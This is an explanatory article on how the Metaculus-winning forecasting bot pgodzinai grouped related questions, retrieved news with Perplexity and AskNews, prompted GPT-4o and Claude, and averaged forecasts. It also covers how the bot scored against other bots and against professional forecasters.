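# How Phil Godzin's forecasting bot pgodzinai works: question grouping, news retrieval, prompting and averaging

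## The builder, the tournament and the published account

pgodzinai is an automated forecasting program, or bot: it takes a question about a future event, gathers news about it and returns a probability. Phil Godzin, a staff software engineer with a bachelor's degree in computer science from Columbia University, built it on top of commercial language models, which are AI systems such as GPT-4o and Claude that read and write text. The bot became known when it won the AI forecasting tournament that Metaculus held in the last quarter of 2024. Metaculus runs a website where people forecast public events and earn scores for accuracy, and it set up the tournament to find out how close bots come to the best of those people.

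Godzin won by a wide margin and estimates that he spent no more than 40 hours on the bot. Nearly everything public about how it works comes from a few paragraphs in Molly Hickman and Tom Liptay's *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, which Metaculus published in February 2025 with Godzin's permission.

### The tournament

The contest was the second in a series of four. Forty-four bots competed for $30,000 on 402 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Donald Trump's net favorability rating on December 27 would be above -4 and whether home prices in Virginia Beach would show a yearly rise of at least 4%. When Metaculus announced the series, it said that only bots could enter and that it would score only the forecast standing when a question closed. It promised five to ten new questions a day, each open for 24 hours, so related questions could be open at the same time. This matters for Godzin's bot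 because it forecasts related questions in groups.

The central rule was "no human in the loop". Under Metaculus's rules for the first contest of the series, a builder could start the program by hand each day, but the program itself had to submit the forecasts. Builders could not let their own opinion on a question influence the bot, or adjust it after previewing its forecasts on open questions. They could improve it during the quarter and test it on closed questions. The bot could consult anything available to a human forecaster, including public forecasts on other sites. Every forecast needed a written rationale, which Metaculus hid from competitors until the question closed. Prize winners had to give Metaculus either their code or a description of their bot.

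Some of this presumably rested on trust. In *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the winners' announcement of January 2025, Metaculus said it would reinforce the rule by opening the next quarter's questions at random times, some for only an hour or two.

Metaculus provided two benchmarks. The first was a group of ten Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their strong forecasting records and pays. They answered 122 of the 402 questions, a subset Metaculus had picked to be a little harder and more uncertain than the rest. The second was a set of four template bots, deliberately simple programs that each used one news search, one short prompt (the written instructions to the model) and one language model. The four differed only in the model. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the following quarter for Metaculus, printed a nearly identical prompt. It tells the model to note the time left, the outcome if nothing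 changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then to state a probability. Other builders could use the template from the beginning, and many probably did.

### How the scoring works

All the scores derive from the logarithmic score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this is ln(*p*), the natural logarithm of the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 100% to the right outcome gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative number. Overconfidence can lower the score sharply. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

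The score is also "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six scores -0.45 on average by saying so, compared with -0.54 for a forecast of 5% and -0.50 for one of 30%.

The peer score turns this into a comparison between entrants:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the other entrants on that question)

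A peer score of zero is average, and higher is better. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so difficulty has little effect on the peer score. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. It gives closely related questions less weight, which limits how much a bot can gain or lose on any one group of them.

Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. pgodzinai's worst result against the Pros came on a question about whether Miami's lowest temperature in December 2024 would be at or above Anchorage's highest. pgodzinai put 12% on Yes, while the median Pro forecast was 86%. The question resolved Yes, so pgodzinai's score was 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = -196.9.

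When a question resolves No, the calculation uses the probabilities of No. pgodzinai gave a 37% chance that at least two million Alabama residents would be living in drought at the end of the year, while the Pros gave 91%. That did not happen, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.63/0.09) = 194.6, its best result. The scores on the two questions almost cancel out. At full weight, either one alone would move an average over 96 questions by about two points, which gives some idea of how noisy such averages are.

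### Results against other bots

pgodzinai took first place and $9,658. Metaculus paid the runner-up, MWG, $4,477. Since prize shares follow the square of the summed peer score, Godzin's total must have been roughly one and a half times MWG's. Metaculus also calculated that its community prediction, a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, would have come second.

The best measure of the bot against its competitors comes from the 280 questions that the Pros did not answer. Metaculus reported these averages, among others:

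| Bot | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| pgodzinai | 13.2 | 8.3 to 18.1 |
| MWG | 8.8 | 3.3 to 14.4 |
| annabot | 7.9 | 4.7 to 11.1 |
| histerio | 7.9 | 3.5 to 12.2 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 7.6 | 3.3 to 11.8 |
| Template bot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 6.2 | -0.4 to 12.7 |
| Template bot with o1-preview | 4.6 | -2.7 to 12.0 |

The quarter's results are very strong evidence that pgodzinai was better than the average entrant (p < 0.0000005). Metaculus also suggested that it was significantly better than the other bots, because among those that had answered more than half of the questions, only MWG's average fell inside pgodzinai's interval. This argument is loose, because checking whether one bot's average lies inside another's interval does not test the difference between the two, and pgodzinai's interval overlaps with that of every other bot in the table.

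### Why the "bot team" was one bot

For the comparison with the Pros, Metaculus had planned to use the median forecast of up to ten of the best bots. It ranked the bots by the lower ends of their intervals on the bot-only questions, then calculated the baseline score that the median of the top one, the top two and so on up to ten would have received on those questions. The baseline score is a rescaled log score on which a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100.

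pgodzinai alone earned 29.04. Adding annabot brought the figure down to 28.43, a third bot brought it down to 25.12, and the full ten reached 26.27. So the "team" was pgodzinai. One quarter earlier the method had selected nine bots. The margin between one bot and two was only 0.6 points, and a slightly different set of questions could easily have produced a pair. Still, Metaculus chose the team on questions that the Pros never answered, so the choice could not exploit the bot's luck on the questions used for the comparison itself.

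### Results against the Pros

Over 96 weighted questions, pgodzinai's average head-to-head score against the Pro median was -8.9, with a 95% interval from -18.8 to 1. (Metaculus did not explain how 122 questions became 96. The lower weights for related questions probably account for much of the drop, since the 280 bot-only questions also shrank to a total weight of 237.6.) If the true chance were 50% on every question, a forecaster who randomly said 30% or 70% would lose by about the same average score to one who always said 50%.

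The p-value was 0.079, meaning that if the bot and the Pros were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the bot had caught up. Readers of the post, which was subtitled "Bots Are Closing The Gap", objected in the comments that significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. A study with a single question would not have found a significant difference either. The authors conceded the point and called their title "a bit dramatic". The narrowing it refers to, from -11.3 in the third quarter to -8.9 in the fourth, was also not significant.

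The interval runs from a tiny lead for the bot to a deficit twice the measured one, and nearly all of it is on the Pros' side. The p-value of 0.079 comes from a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction. In 2025 Metaculus also reported one-sided tests of whether the Pros were better. Such a test on the late 2024 data would give a p-value of about 0.04, and the Pros' lead would count as significant.

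Bot teams also trailed the Pros in the next two quarters, by 17.7 and 20.0 points, according to Metaculus. Both gaps were clearly significant, though those tournaments also had numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were harder for bots. In spring 2026, a bot team came within 1.25 points of the Pros, but Metaculus warned against mistaking the result for a tie.

Two further measures help show where the Pros' advantage lies. The first is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Both pgodzinai and the Pros appeared well calibrated, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. About a third of the questions resolved Yes, so someone who answered 33% every time would also have been well calibrated.

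Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. It is the average forecast on the first group minus the average on the second. The Pros scored 44 percentage points and pgodzinai 26. On questions that resolved Yes, the bot's forecasts were spread almost evenly across the whole range and averaged 50%. The Pros' forecasts were also more extreme. Their lowest fifth averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot.

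### The published account and its limits

Godzin estimated that he spent 15 to 40 hours on the bot in total, or one to three hours a week. Metaculus advertised this to newcomers as $240 an hour, based on 40 hours of work. At 15 hours, the rate would exceed $600. Six of the 12 winning entries for which Metaculus tabulated working time took 80 hours or more, so the hours he worked do not explain his win.

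The published description of the bot is second-hand. Metaculus surveyed the prize winners about their bots, published most of the answers only as totals, and got Godzin's permission to say more about his bot. The description is therefore probably condensed from what he told Metaculus. When a reader asked about the code and the prompts, Hickman replied that the code is not public.

Web searches for Godzin's name and the bot's username turn up no description of the bot by Godzin himself. Metaculus's later collections of advice from bot makers do not help, because the contributors are anonymous. Wilson and Bash labelled them "Bot A", "Bot B" and so on, and *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers, Spring 2026* does not name them either. The closest thing to a primary record is the rationales that the bot posted under individual questions, which Metaculus used when it looked into the bot's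 errors.

The prompts are available only in paraphrase. Metaculus wrote that Godzin "settled on" his mix of models, which suggests that he tried others first. If he did so during the quarter, as the rules allowed, more than one version of the bot contributed to the peer score of 13.2. More importantly, Godzin suspects that grouping questions contributed much to the bot's performance, but neither he nor Metaculus published a test of the bot with one of its parts removed. The published account also doesn't rule out extreme luck, although the bot's high placings in later tournaments make luck alone an unlikely explanation.

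As Metaculus described it, the bot worked in this order:

1. A language model groups related questions, so that the bot can forecast them in batches.
2. Perplexity, an AI search service, and AskNews, a news service for software, supply recent and older reports.
3. A language model summarises the AskNews articles that are relevant to the question.
4. GPT-4o answers the final prompt three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, which yields eight probabilities.
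5. The program discards the two most extreme values and submits the average of the other six.

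## Grouping related questions before forecasting

The bot first uses a language model to group related questions so that it can forecast them in batches. Godzin did this to keep forecasts on related questions consistent with one another, and he suspects that much of his success came from this step.

Related questions were common in the late 2024 tournament because Metaculus asked only binary (yes-or-no) questions. To ask which of four candidates would win an award, for instance, it had to ask a separate question about each. If exactly one of them must win, the four probabilities should sum to 100%. Other groups of questions differed only in a threshold, such as whether Joe Biden would sign more than two, more than three, or more than four executive orders. Signing more than three means also signing more than two, so the probability of more than three cannot be higher than the probability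 of more than two.

Bots had often broken these rules in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus reported that their probabilities for the options of a single split question often added up to more than 150%. This was probably because most bots forecast each question separately. A model given only one candidate has little reason to account for the others, and if it gives each of ten candidates a cautious 15%, the total is 150%.

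Batching related questions gives the model all the options at once. The other questions may also identify rival candidates that a single question might not mention. But one misreading of the news can spoil every forecast in the batch.

The bot's last step, averaging the runs, may undo some of the coherence. Presumably each of the eight runs returned a probability for every question in the batch. If the probabilities in every run sum to 100%, so do their plain averages. But if the program discards the two most extreme values separately for each question, it may discard different runs for different options, and the averages may no longer sum to 100%. The averages for a ladder of questions stay in order as long as every run respects the order and the program drops the highest and lowest value on each question.

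### What incoherence costs

Suppose a bot gives 60%, 45%, 30% and 25% to four options, exactly one of which will win. These probabilities add up to 160%. Dividing each by 1.6 brings the total to 100% and gives 37.5%, 28.1%, 18.8% and 15.6%.

The table shows 100 times the total log score over the four binary questions. If the first option wins, the original forecasts score 100 × (ln 0.60 + ln 0.55 + ln 0.70 + ln 0.75) = -175.3, where 0.55, 0.70 and 0.75 are the probabilities the bot gave to the other three options losing.

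| Winning option | Original forecasts | Rescaled forecasts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (60%) | -175.3 | -168.9 | 6.4 |
| Second (45%) | -235.9 | -211.6 | 24.3 |
| Third (30%) | -300.6 | -264.4 | 36.2 |
| Fourth (25%) | -325.7 | -286.4 | 39.3 |

Rescaling raises the score whichever option wins. The other entrants' scores stay the same, so the peer score rises by the full amount, before Metaculus reduces the weight of related questions. If the rescaled probabilities were right, the average gain would be about 22 points for the set, or 5.5 per question.

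The rescaling is only an illustration. According to Metaculus, Godzin had the model reason about the set together, and Metaculus mentions no arithmetic correction afterwards. Dividing by a constant is also a crude correction. Forecasts of 95%, 30%, 20% and 15% also total 160%, but rescaling cuts the favourite to 59% and lowers the bot's score by about 17 points if the favourite wins.

A better repair is to lower all four log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the same amount until the probabilities sum to 100%. This turns the second set into 81.5%, 9.1%, 5.5% and 3.9%, and gains about 40 points whichever option wins. On the first set, it gains about 21.5 points.

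This repair works for any such set whose probabilities don't sum to 1. The winner affects the total score only through its own log-odds, and the repair shifts every option's log-odds equally, so the gain is the same whichever option wins. The gain is also positive. Because the log score is proper, the repaired probabilities would score better on average than the original ones if the repaired ones were true, and a gain that is the same in every case equals its average. So a bot with incoherent forecasts on a set loses points whichever option wins.

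The same holds for questions that differ only in their threshold. Suppose a bot gives 40% to "more than two orders" and 55% to "more than three". Moving both forecasts to 47.5% gains about 2 points if the president signs two or fewer, 33 if he signs exactly three and 2.5 if he signs more.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed loss to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. In one example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. Someone could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, each paying $1 if that party wins, and collect $1.20 while owing at most $1. For the study, a program generated logically related questions, put them to language-model forecasters and calculated how much a trader could make from the answers. Forecasters that did better on these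 checks also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probabilities against what happened.

That is some support for Godzin's idea, though a correlation across forecasters may only mean that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. It does not show how much a given bot improves when its builder makes it more consistent.

A rough estimate of the gain from coherence alone in late 2024 depends on how many questions belonged to sets and how heavily Metaculus discounted them. On the 280 bot-only questions, the discounts removed the equivalent of about 42 questions. If these were 14 sets of four, each counting as a single question, a coherent bot would add about 0.3 points to its overall average, at 5.5 points per set. If they were instead 140 related questions with a weight of 0.7 each, it would add about 2.3 points.

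Both figures assume that rival bots were as incoherent as the one in the first example, but they may have been more coherent than that. Under these guesses, coherence alone explains at most about half of pgodzinai's 4.4-point lead over MWG, and much less of its whole score. Grouping could have contributed more if reading the questions together also helped the model judge which option was likely to win.

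### Godzin's prediction and the later tournaments

Godzin expected that his edge might disappear in early 2025, when Metaculus would start asking multiple-choice and numeric questions directly. A bot answers a multiple-choice question with probabilities that must sum to 100%. It answers a numeric question with a probability distribution, in which exceeding a higher threshold can never be more likely than exceeding a lower one. Every bot's forecasts on such questions would therefore be coherent, even if its builder had done nothing to ensure it.

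According to Metaculus, 22% of the questions in the first quarter of 2025 were multiple-choice, 21% were numeric and the rest were binary. pgodzinai lost its first place that quarter. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) names manticAI, acm_bot and GreeneiBot2 as the three best bots that Metaculus did not run itself. pgodzinai was still among the ten bots that Metaculus picked to face the Pros, based on their scores on the other questions. On binary questions alone, it came second, behind manticAI.

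The bot lost ground on the new question types, as Godzin had predicted, but his explanation isn't the only one that fits. Numeric questions also required builders to write new code, so a bot could fall behind on them for reasons unrelated to coherence. The bot's second place on binary questions is some evidence against the idea that grouping was the main source of its strength. Metaculus could now ask multiple-choice questions directly and had less reason to split them into binary ones, so the binary questions probably included fewer sets of related questions than before, yet pgodzinai was still one of the best bots on them.

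The multiple-choice results also show that coherence does little to guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can be coherent by giving four options 25% each. Against the Pros, the bot team's average head-to-head score was -37.5 on multiple-choice questions, compared with -9.8 on binary and -8.7 on numeric ones. There were only 24 multiple-choice questions, but the score was similar in the second quarter (-32.9 on 17 questions).

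A change in Metaculus's question schedule provides a better test of Godzin's explanation. In early 2025, Metaculus opened ten questions at once, at a random hour each weekday, and closed them at the end of that hour. From the second quarter on, it opened them one at a time and closed each before opening the next. Bots could then no longer forecast a group of open questions together. They could still look back at their own earlier forecasts, but there is no public information on whether pgodzinai did.

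| Tournament | Questions open at the same time | Bots | pgodzinai's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Several, for 24 hours | 44 | First |
| First quarter of 2025 | Ten, for up to an hour | 45 | Below the top three outside bots; second on binary questions |
| Second quarter of 2025 | One, for two hours | 96 | Second among outside bots |
| Spring 2026 | One, for an hour and a half | 173 | Seventh |

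Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) lists pgodzinai in second place with a prize of $4,563, behind a bot called Panshul42, which won $7,550. Among all 96 bots, pgodzinai was third at best, because one of Metaculus's own bots, which used OpenAI's o3 model, came second overall.

In spring 2026, pgodzinai averaged 13.5 points per question (95% interval 9.4 to 17.6), according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9. Metaculus noted that none of the top ten scored clearly better than the others, so exact rank means little. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, at least ten bots finished ahead of pgodzinai.

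pgodzinai thus did well in two tournaments in which it could not batch open questions. Something else in the bot must have been good enough to keep it near the top. This doesn't refute Godzin, who never said that grouping was the only reason for his success. He won by a wide margin when the questions came in sets and has not won any of the later tournaments for which his placing is known (three out of five, not counting fall 2025 and summer 2026). That is roughly what one would expect if grouping had added a few points to an already strong bot.

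It is also what one would expect if the rivals had caught up, and they did improve. Metaculus kept one template bot on GPT-4o, with only small changes to its prompt and news source, and it fell from 17th of 44 in late 2024 to 44th of 45 and then 82nd of 96. The field also kept growing and had reached 274 bots by summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). By spring 2026, all of the ten best outside bots whose builders answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series. After the fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* concluded that scaffolding (everything a builder adds around the model) matters much more once everyone has a frontier model.

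pgodzinai has probably changed as well. Godzin had said that he would add new models in early 2025, and a bot that still relied on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have struggled to finish seventh in 2026. The changes may not have taken much work: in mid-2025 he still put his total development time at 16 to 40 hours, about the same range as before.

Comparing average peer scores doesn't settle the question either. The averages were almost identical, at 13.2 in late 2024 and 13.5 in spring 2026, but a peer score measures a bot against the other entrants, and the later field was larger and used much better models.

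The forecasts from late 2024 could be better evidence than any later placing. Metaculus often shares its data with researchers, who could add up the probabilities that pgodzinai and its rivals each gave to the parts of a split question, then compare the bot's lead on split questions with its lead on standalone ones. If Godzin is right about grouping, the lead should be clearly larger on the split questions.

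## Gathering news with Perplexity and AskNews

After grouping the questions, the bot collects news about them. Without outside sources, a language model can draw only on its training data, which ended in 2023 for GPT-4o and in early 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model's training data therefore included the result of the November 2024 US presidential election.

Forecasts can be much less accurate without fresh information. *Automated Oracle* cites a live test of the AIA Forecaster, another AI forecasting system, on questions from prediction markets. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the system without search must often have been confident and wrong. The test covered only 64 markets, according to Metaculus, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

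### The two branches

Godzin used both Perplexity, which searches the web and writes an answer to a written request, and AskNews, which returns news articles for a query. Metaculus noted that many bots in the late 2024 tournament used one or the other.

For Perplexity, Godzin chose llama-3.1-sonar-huge-128k-online, a model that searched the web before answering. Perplexity had built it on the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and it could take in about 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. Godzin's prompt was several paragraphs long and gave the model different instructions about which news to focus on for competitions (such as elections and chess tournaments), market prices and diseases.

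Metaculus did not publish the wording, but such distinctions are probably there because different questions require different data. Forecasting a chess tournament requires the current standings and the remaining games, while forecasting a share price requires today's price and how much it usually moves. A disease question often depends on the latest weekly count. A general request for news might return plenty of commentary but omit the necessary numbers.

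Bot makers disagree about this kind of instruction. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers, Spring 2026*, one recommends "very different processes depending on the question type", while another prefers to teach the model good general judgement because no builder can foresee every case.

The bot fetched as many recent and historical articles from AskNews as the service allowed. A language model then summarised the ones relevant to the question for use in the final prompt. Recent articles help the bot catch late developments, while older ones give background and show how similar situations turned out. Fetching the maximum number makes the bot less likely to miss a crucial article, but it also brings in a lot of irrelevant text, which the summarising step removes.

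The summarising model can drop a figure or present an old one as current. One builder in the spring 2026 collection called the move from model-written research to raw search results their "biggest win", but they also cut the bot from 13 model roles to two models, so it's hard to say how much the raw results contributed. Godzin's 2024 design was close to the one this builder abandoned. Perplexity's answer and the AskNews summary were both model-written, so the forecasting models probably never saw an original article.

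Godzin also has not published which model wrote the summaries, how many articles AskNews returned, or whether the bot searched once per question or once per group. Searching once per group would give every question in it the same facts but cover each subject, such as a candidate in an election, in less depth. Separate searches would go deeper but might return contradictory facts, which would undermine the coherence Godzin wanted from grouping.

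As far as the published account shows, both searches ran once, before the forecast, so a forecasting model could not look up a number missing from the results.

### The Nvidia error

One question was whether Nvidia would have the largest market capitalisation in the world at the end of 2024. The company was worth about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and forecast a 72% chance of Yes. pgodzinai gave the value as $1.2 trillion in its comments and forecast 3%.

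Given that figure, 3% was a sensible forecast, because a company worth a third as much as its largest rivals has almost no chance of overtaking them by the end of the year. But the figure was wrong, and probably a year old, since Nvidia had been worth about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023. It may have come from one of the historical articles or from a model's training data. Either the two searches did not return the current value, or one of the models did not use it.

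The question resolved No, so the bot's head-to-head score was 100 × ln(0.97/0.28) = 124.3, its third-best result against the Pros. If Nvidia had finished first, the score would have been 100 × ln(0.03/0.72) = -317.8. If the true probability was 72%, as the Pros forecast, a forecast of 3% would lose about 194 points on average. A Yes resolution would have lowered the bot's average against the Pros from -8.9 to about -13.5 if the question counted at full weight. Metaculus used the question as an example of a forecaster getting lucky.

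Averaging the bot's eight forecasts does little to guard against such errors if all eight use the same research, as they seem to have done. One builder told Metaculus in early 2025 that even one wrong or invented item can throw a forecast off a lot, and that averaging many runs reduces the effect only "a bit".

### Retrieval and the gap to the Pros

Metaculus's subjective impression was that pgodzinai's written rationales generally covered the right factors and were well reasoned, but that the Pros seemed better at finding information. Nvidia was the only example it gave. Another bot builder independently reached a similar view. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice* starts from the premise that AI forecasters generally reason well enough and that their main weakness is a tendency to make up facts.

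The bot's discrimination, or how well its forecasts separated Yes questions from No questions, was 26 percentage points, compared with 44 for the Pros. This gap fits the explanation above. A forecaster who knew as much as the Pros on 59% of the questions, and could only give the overall rate of Yes answers on the rest, would have a discrimination of 0.59 × 44, or about 26 points. That forecaster would still be well calibrated, as pgodzinai appeared to be.

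Errors like the Nvidia one, in which the bot relied on a false figure rather than lacking information, were probably not the usual problem, because a bot that often made confident forecasts from false figures would be poorly calibrated. This evidence is weak, though, because Metaculus checked calibration on five groups of only about two dozen questions each. Weaker reasoning from the same facts could also have produced the gap in discrimination.

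The questions on which the bot and the Pros disagreed most point to missing data. Metaculus listed the bot's five worst and five best results against the Pros, and eight of these ten questions depended on a regularly published figure. Besides Nvidia's value, they concerned temperatures in Miami and Anchorage, home prices in Virginia Beach, Trump's favorability, whooping cough cases in New Zealand, air quality in New Delhi, dairy recalls, and drought in Alabama. The other two were about Andrea Bocelli's concerts and Trump's Cabinet picks. Metaculus saw no systematic theme in the list, and the tournament had many questions of this kind, so eight out of ten may not be unusual.

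Still, news searches are badly suited to such questions, since the latest value is often in a table that no journalist has written about. One builder surveyed in spring 2026 blamed many of their bot's mistakes on not having the latest value. Other builders had their bots open the web page that would settle the question. One surveyed in early 2025 reported success with giving a language model a screenshot of that page. According to Metaculus, GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, did the same. The published account of pgodzinai includes no such step.

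### Later comparisons of search services

Metaculus switched its template bots from Perplexity to AskNews in late 2024 and believed the change had improved them. It then began testing search services by running bots with the same prompt and forecasting model but different search methods.

| Tournament | Forecasting model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | AskNews ahead of Perplexity and Exa |
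| Second quarter of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | AskNews first, Perplexity second |
| Second quarter of 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Two Perplexity models first and second, AskNews third |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity 3.47 points per question, AskNews 3.23 |

In the first quarter of 2025, AskNews had a noticeable but not statistically significant lead over Perplexity and Exa, another search service. The lead also depended on which questions were counted. On the 48 binary questions that the Pros also answered, the Perplexity bot came sixth in a joint ranking of individual Pros and bots, and Metaculus mentioned no other bot in the top ten.

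The test was also a poor guide to how useful Perplexity was to Godzin, who was already sending it several paragraphs of instructions. According to Metaculus, its own bots sent Perplexity only the text of the question until the second quarter, when they began sending all the question's details. Perplexity then came out ahead of AskNews with DeepSeek-R1 as the forecasting model. The fuller request may have helped, although the error bars overlapped a lot and the order was different with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

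In spring 2026, Metaculus compared eleven search set-ups, all with DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that no provider was clearly better than another. That is true of the top two, whose 95% intervals were -2.0 to 9.0 for Perplexity and -0.3 to 6.8 for AskNews. But two Exa set-ups and Google's search with Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly clearly worse than AskNews, whose interval lay entirely above theirs.

One set-up did no research, and its interval overlapped with that of AskNews. A test that can't clearly distinguish AskNews from no search is unlikely to distinguish AskNews from Perplexity.

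In May 2026, Metaculus published *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, a study covering the first two quarters and the fall of 2025. According to Metaculus's summary, no search provider had a statistically significant or consistent advantage, and the best provider changed from season to season.

### Whether two sources are better than one

None of these comparisons, as Metaculus describes them, included a bot that combined AskNews with Perplexity. They suggest that the choice between the two mattered little, but they do not show whether Godzin gained anything by using both.

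The evidence for combining sources comes from surveys of bot makers. Among the 39 respondents to the survey after the fall 2025 tournament, bots with more research sources tended to score higher (r = 0.42). Prize winners used 1.75 sources on average, compared with 1.00 for the others. Metaculus' *FutureEval* concludes that "Breadth is the predictor". Common combinations among the winners included AskNews and Perplexity with a custom web scraper, a program that extracts text from web pages.

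Using a second source may predict success without causing it, since it may simply be a sign of a more serious effort. Metaculus noted that only ten of the respondents had not won a prize. Their bots also made fewer calls to language models, about 7 per question compared with 28 for the winners, and their builders had generally spent little time on them.

The link was weaker in the spring 2026 survey, where the correlation between the number of sources and the average peer score was 0.19 (p = 0.23). Metaculus also reported figures for particular research methods, based on 42 bots:

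| Research method | Correlation with average peer score |
|---|---|
| Web scraping | +0.33 |
| OpenAI web search | +0.27 |
| AskNews | +0.06 |
| Perplexity | -0.11 |
| Exa | -0.20 |

None of these was significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. Builders who concentrated on research also did somewhat better than those who concentrated on reasoning (a correlation of 0.26 in favour of research), but this too could be chance. Metaculus still advised bot makers to add good web scraping and to put research features ahead of reasoning features, though it said this advice rested partly on its own sense of where things were heading.

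The evidence from successful bots is also inconclusive. GreeneiBot2 won in spring 2026 using AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5's web search together. But the builder of Panshul42, which won in the second quarter of 2025, had started with Perplexity and a research tool from AskNews and then replaced both. The new version ran Google searches and scraped web pages in six or seven steps, so it could presumably follow up on what it had found, which pgodzinai's single round of searches in 2024 did not allow.

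A direct test would be to run the same bot with AskNews alone, with Perplexity alone and with both. It would probably need more questions than one tournament provides. On about 300 questions, the average score of the AskNews bot in spring 2026 had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and reducing that to one point would take about 3,700 questions. Comparing the three versions question by question would take fewer, because many of the same questions would be hard for all three.

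## The prompt, the eight model runs and the trimmed average

Once the bot has its research, it sends GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same final prompt. Metaculus listed some of its contents:

- a role, namely that the model is a superforecaster (a person with an exceptionally accurate forecasting record)
- an explanation of proper scoring, with the advice to treat 0.5% as very different from 5%
- a number of forecasting principles, which Metaculus did not name
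- a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past
- the base rate, or general frequency, of Yes among Metaculus questions, which Godzin gave as 35%

The template bots' prompt also assigned the model a role ("professional forecaster") and included one principle, to give extra weight to the status quo. It had no scoring advice, warning or base rate.

### The parts of the prompt

The scoring advice matters because the log score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Suppose a model is choosing between 0.5% and 5% for an unlikely event. If the event does not happen, 0.5% scores 100 × ln(0.995/0.95) = 4.6 points more than 5%. If it does happen, 0.5% scores 100 × ln(0.005/0.05) = -230 points relative to 5%. One such miss cancels the gain from about 50 successes, so the lower forecast has a better expected score only if the true chance is below about 2%.

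In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested similar instructions on four models, including GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added one instruction at a time to a bare request for a probability and compared the Brier scores on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

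| Added instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the frequency of similar events | -0.011 | -0.016 |
| Superforecaster role (short) | -0.001 | -0.006 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | -0.004 |
| Scoring rule | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

After correction for the number of prompts, the harm from asking for Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and updating it) was significant in both analyses. The benefit of starting from a base rate was significant only in the simpler analysis, which ignores that many forecasts concern the same question. The other three instructions had no clear effect. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined several instructions, as Godzin did. None of these longer prompts reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made the forecasts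 worse.

This is evidence against a large effect from Godzin's prompt, but the models in the test, unlike his bot, had no news to work with. Their average Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were also not much better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In addition, the Brier score is poorly suited to judging advice about tiny probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.990 and one of 5% scores 0.903, a small difference compared with the 230 points that separate them on Metaculus's scale.

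The overconfidence warning may even move forecasts the wrong way. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge towards 50%, such as answering 60% when 85% would be right. Moving their system's averaged forecasts away from 50% improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But Godzin's warning applies to each run, and single runs are more extreme than averages. One anonymous bot builder, who had no professional programming experience and so was not Godzin, told Metaculus in mid-2025 that advice about scoring and overconfidence had helped.

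The base rate of 35% was about right in late 2024, when roughly a third of the questions resolved Yes. But according to Metaculus, only 20% of the binary questions in the second quarter of 2025 resolved Yes. The share was back at 33% in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. If a model starts from 35% when the true rate is 20% and then updates correctly on the evidence, its odds for Yes are 2.15 times too high, so a forecast that should be 50% becomes 68%. pgodzinai still did very well in the second quarter of 2025, so either Godzin had changed the figure or it had little effect on the models' forecasts.

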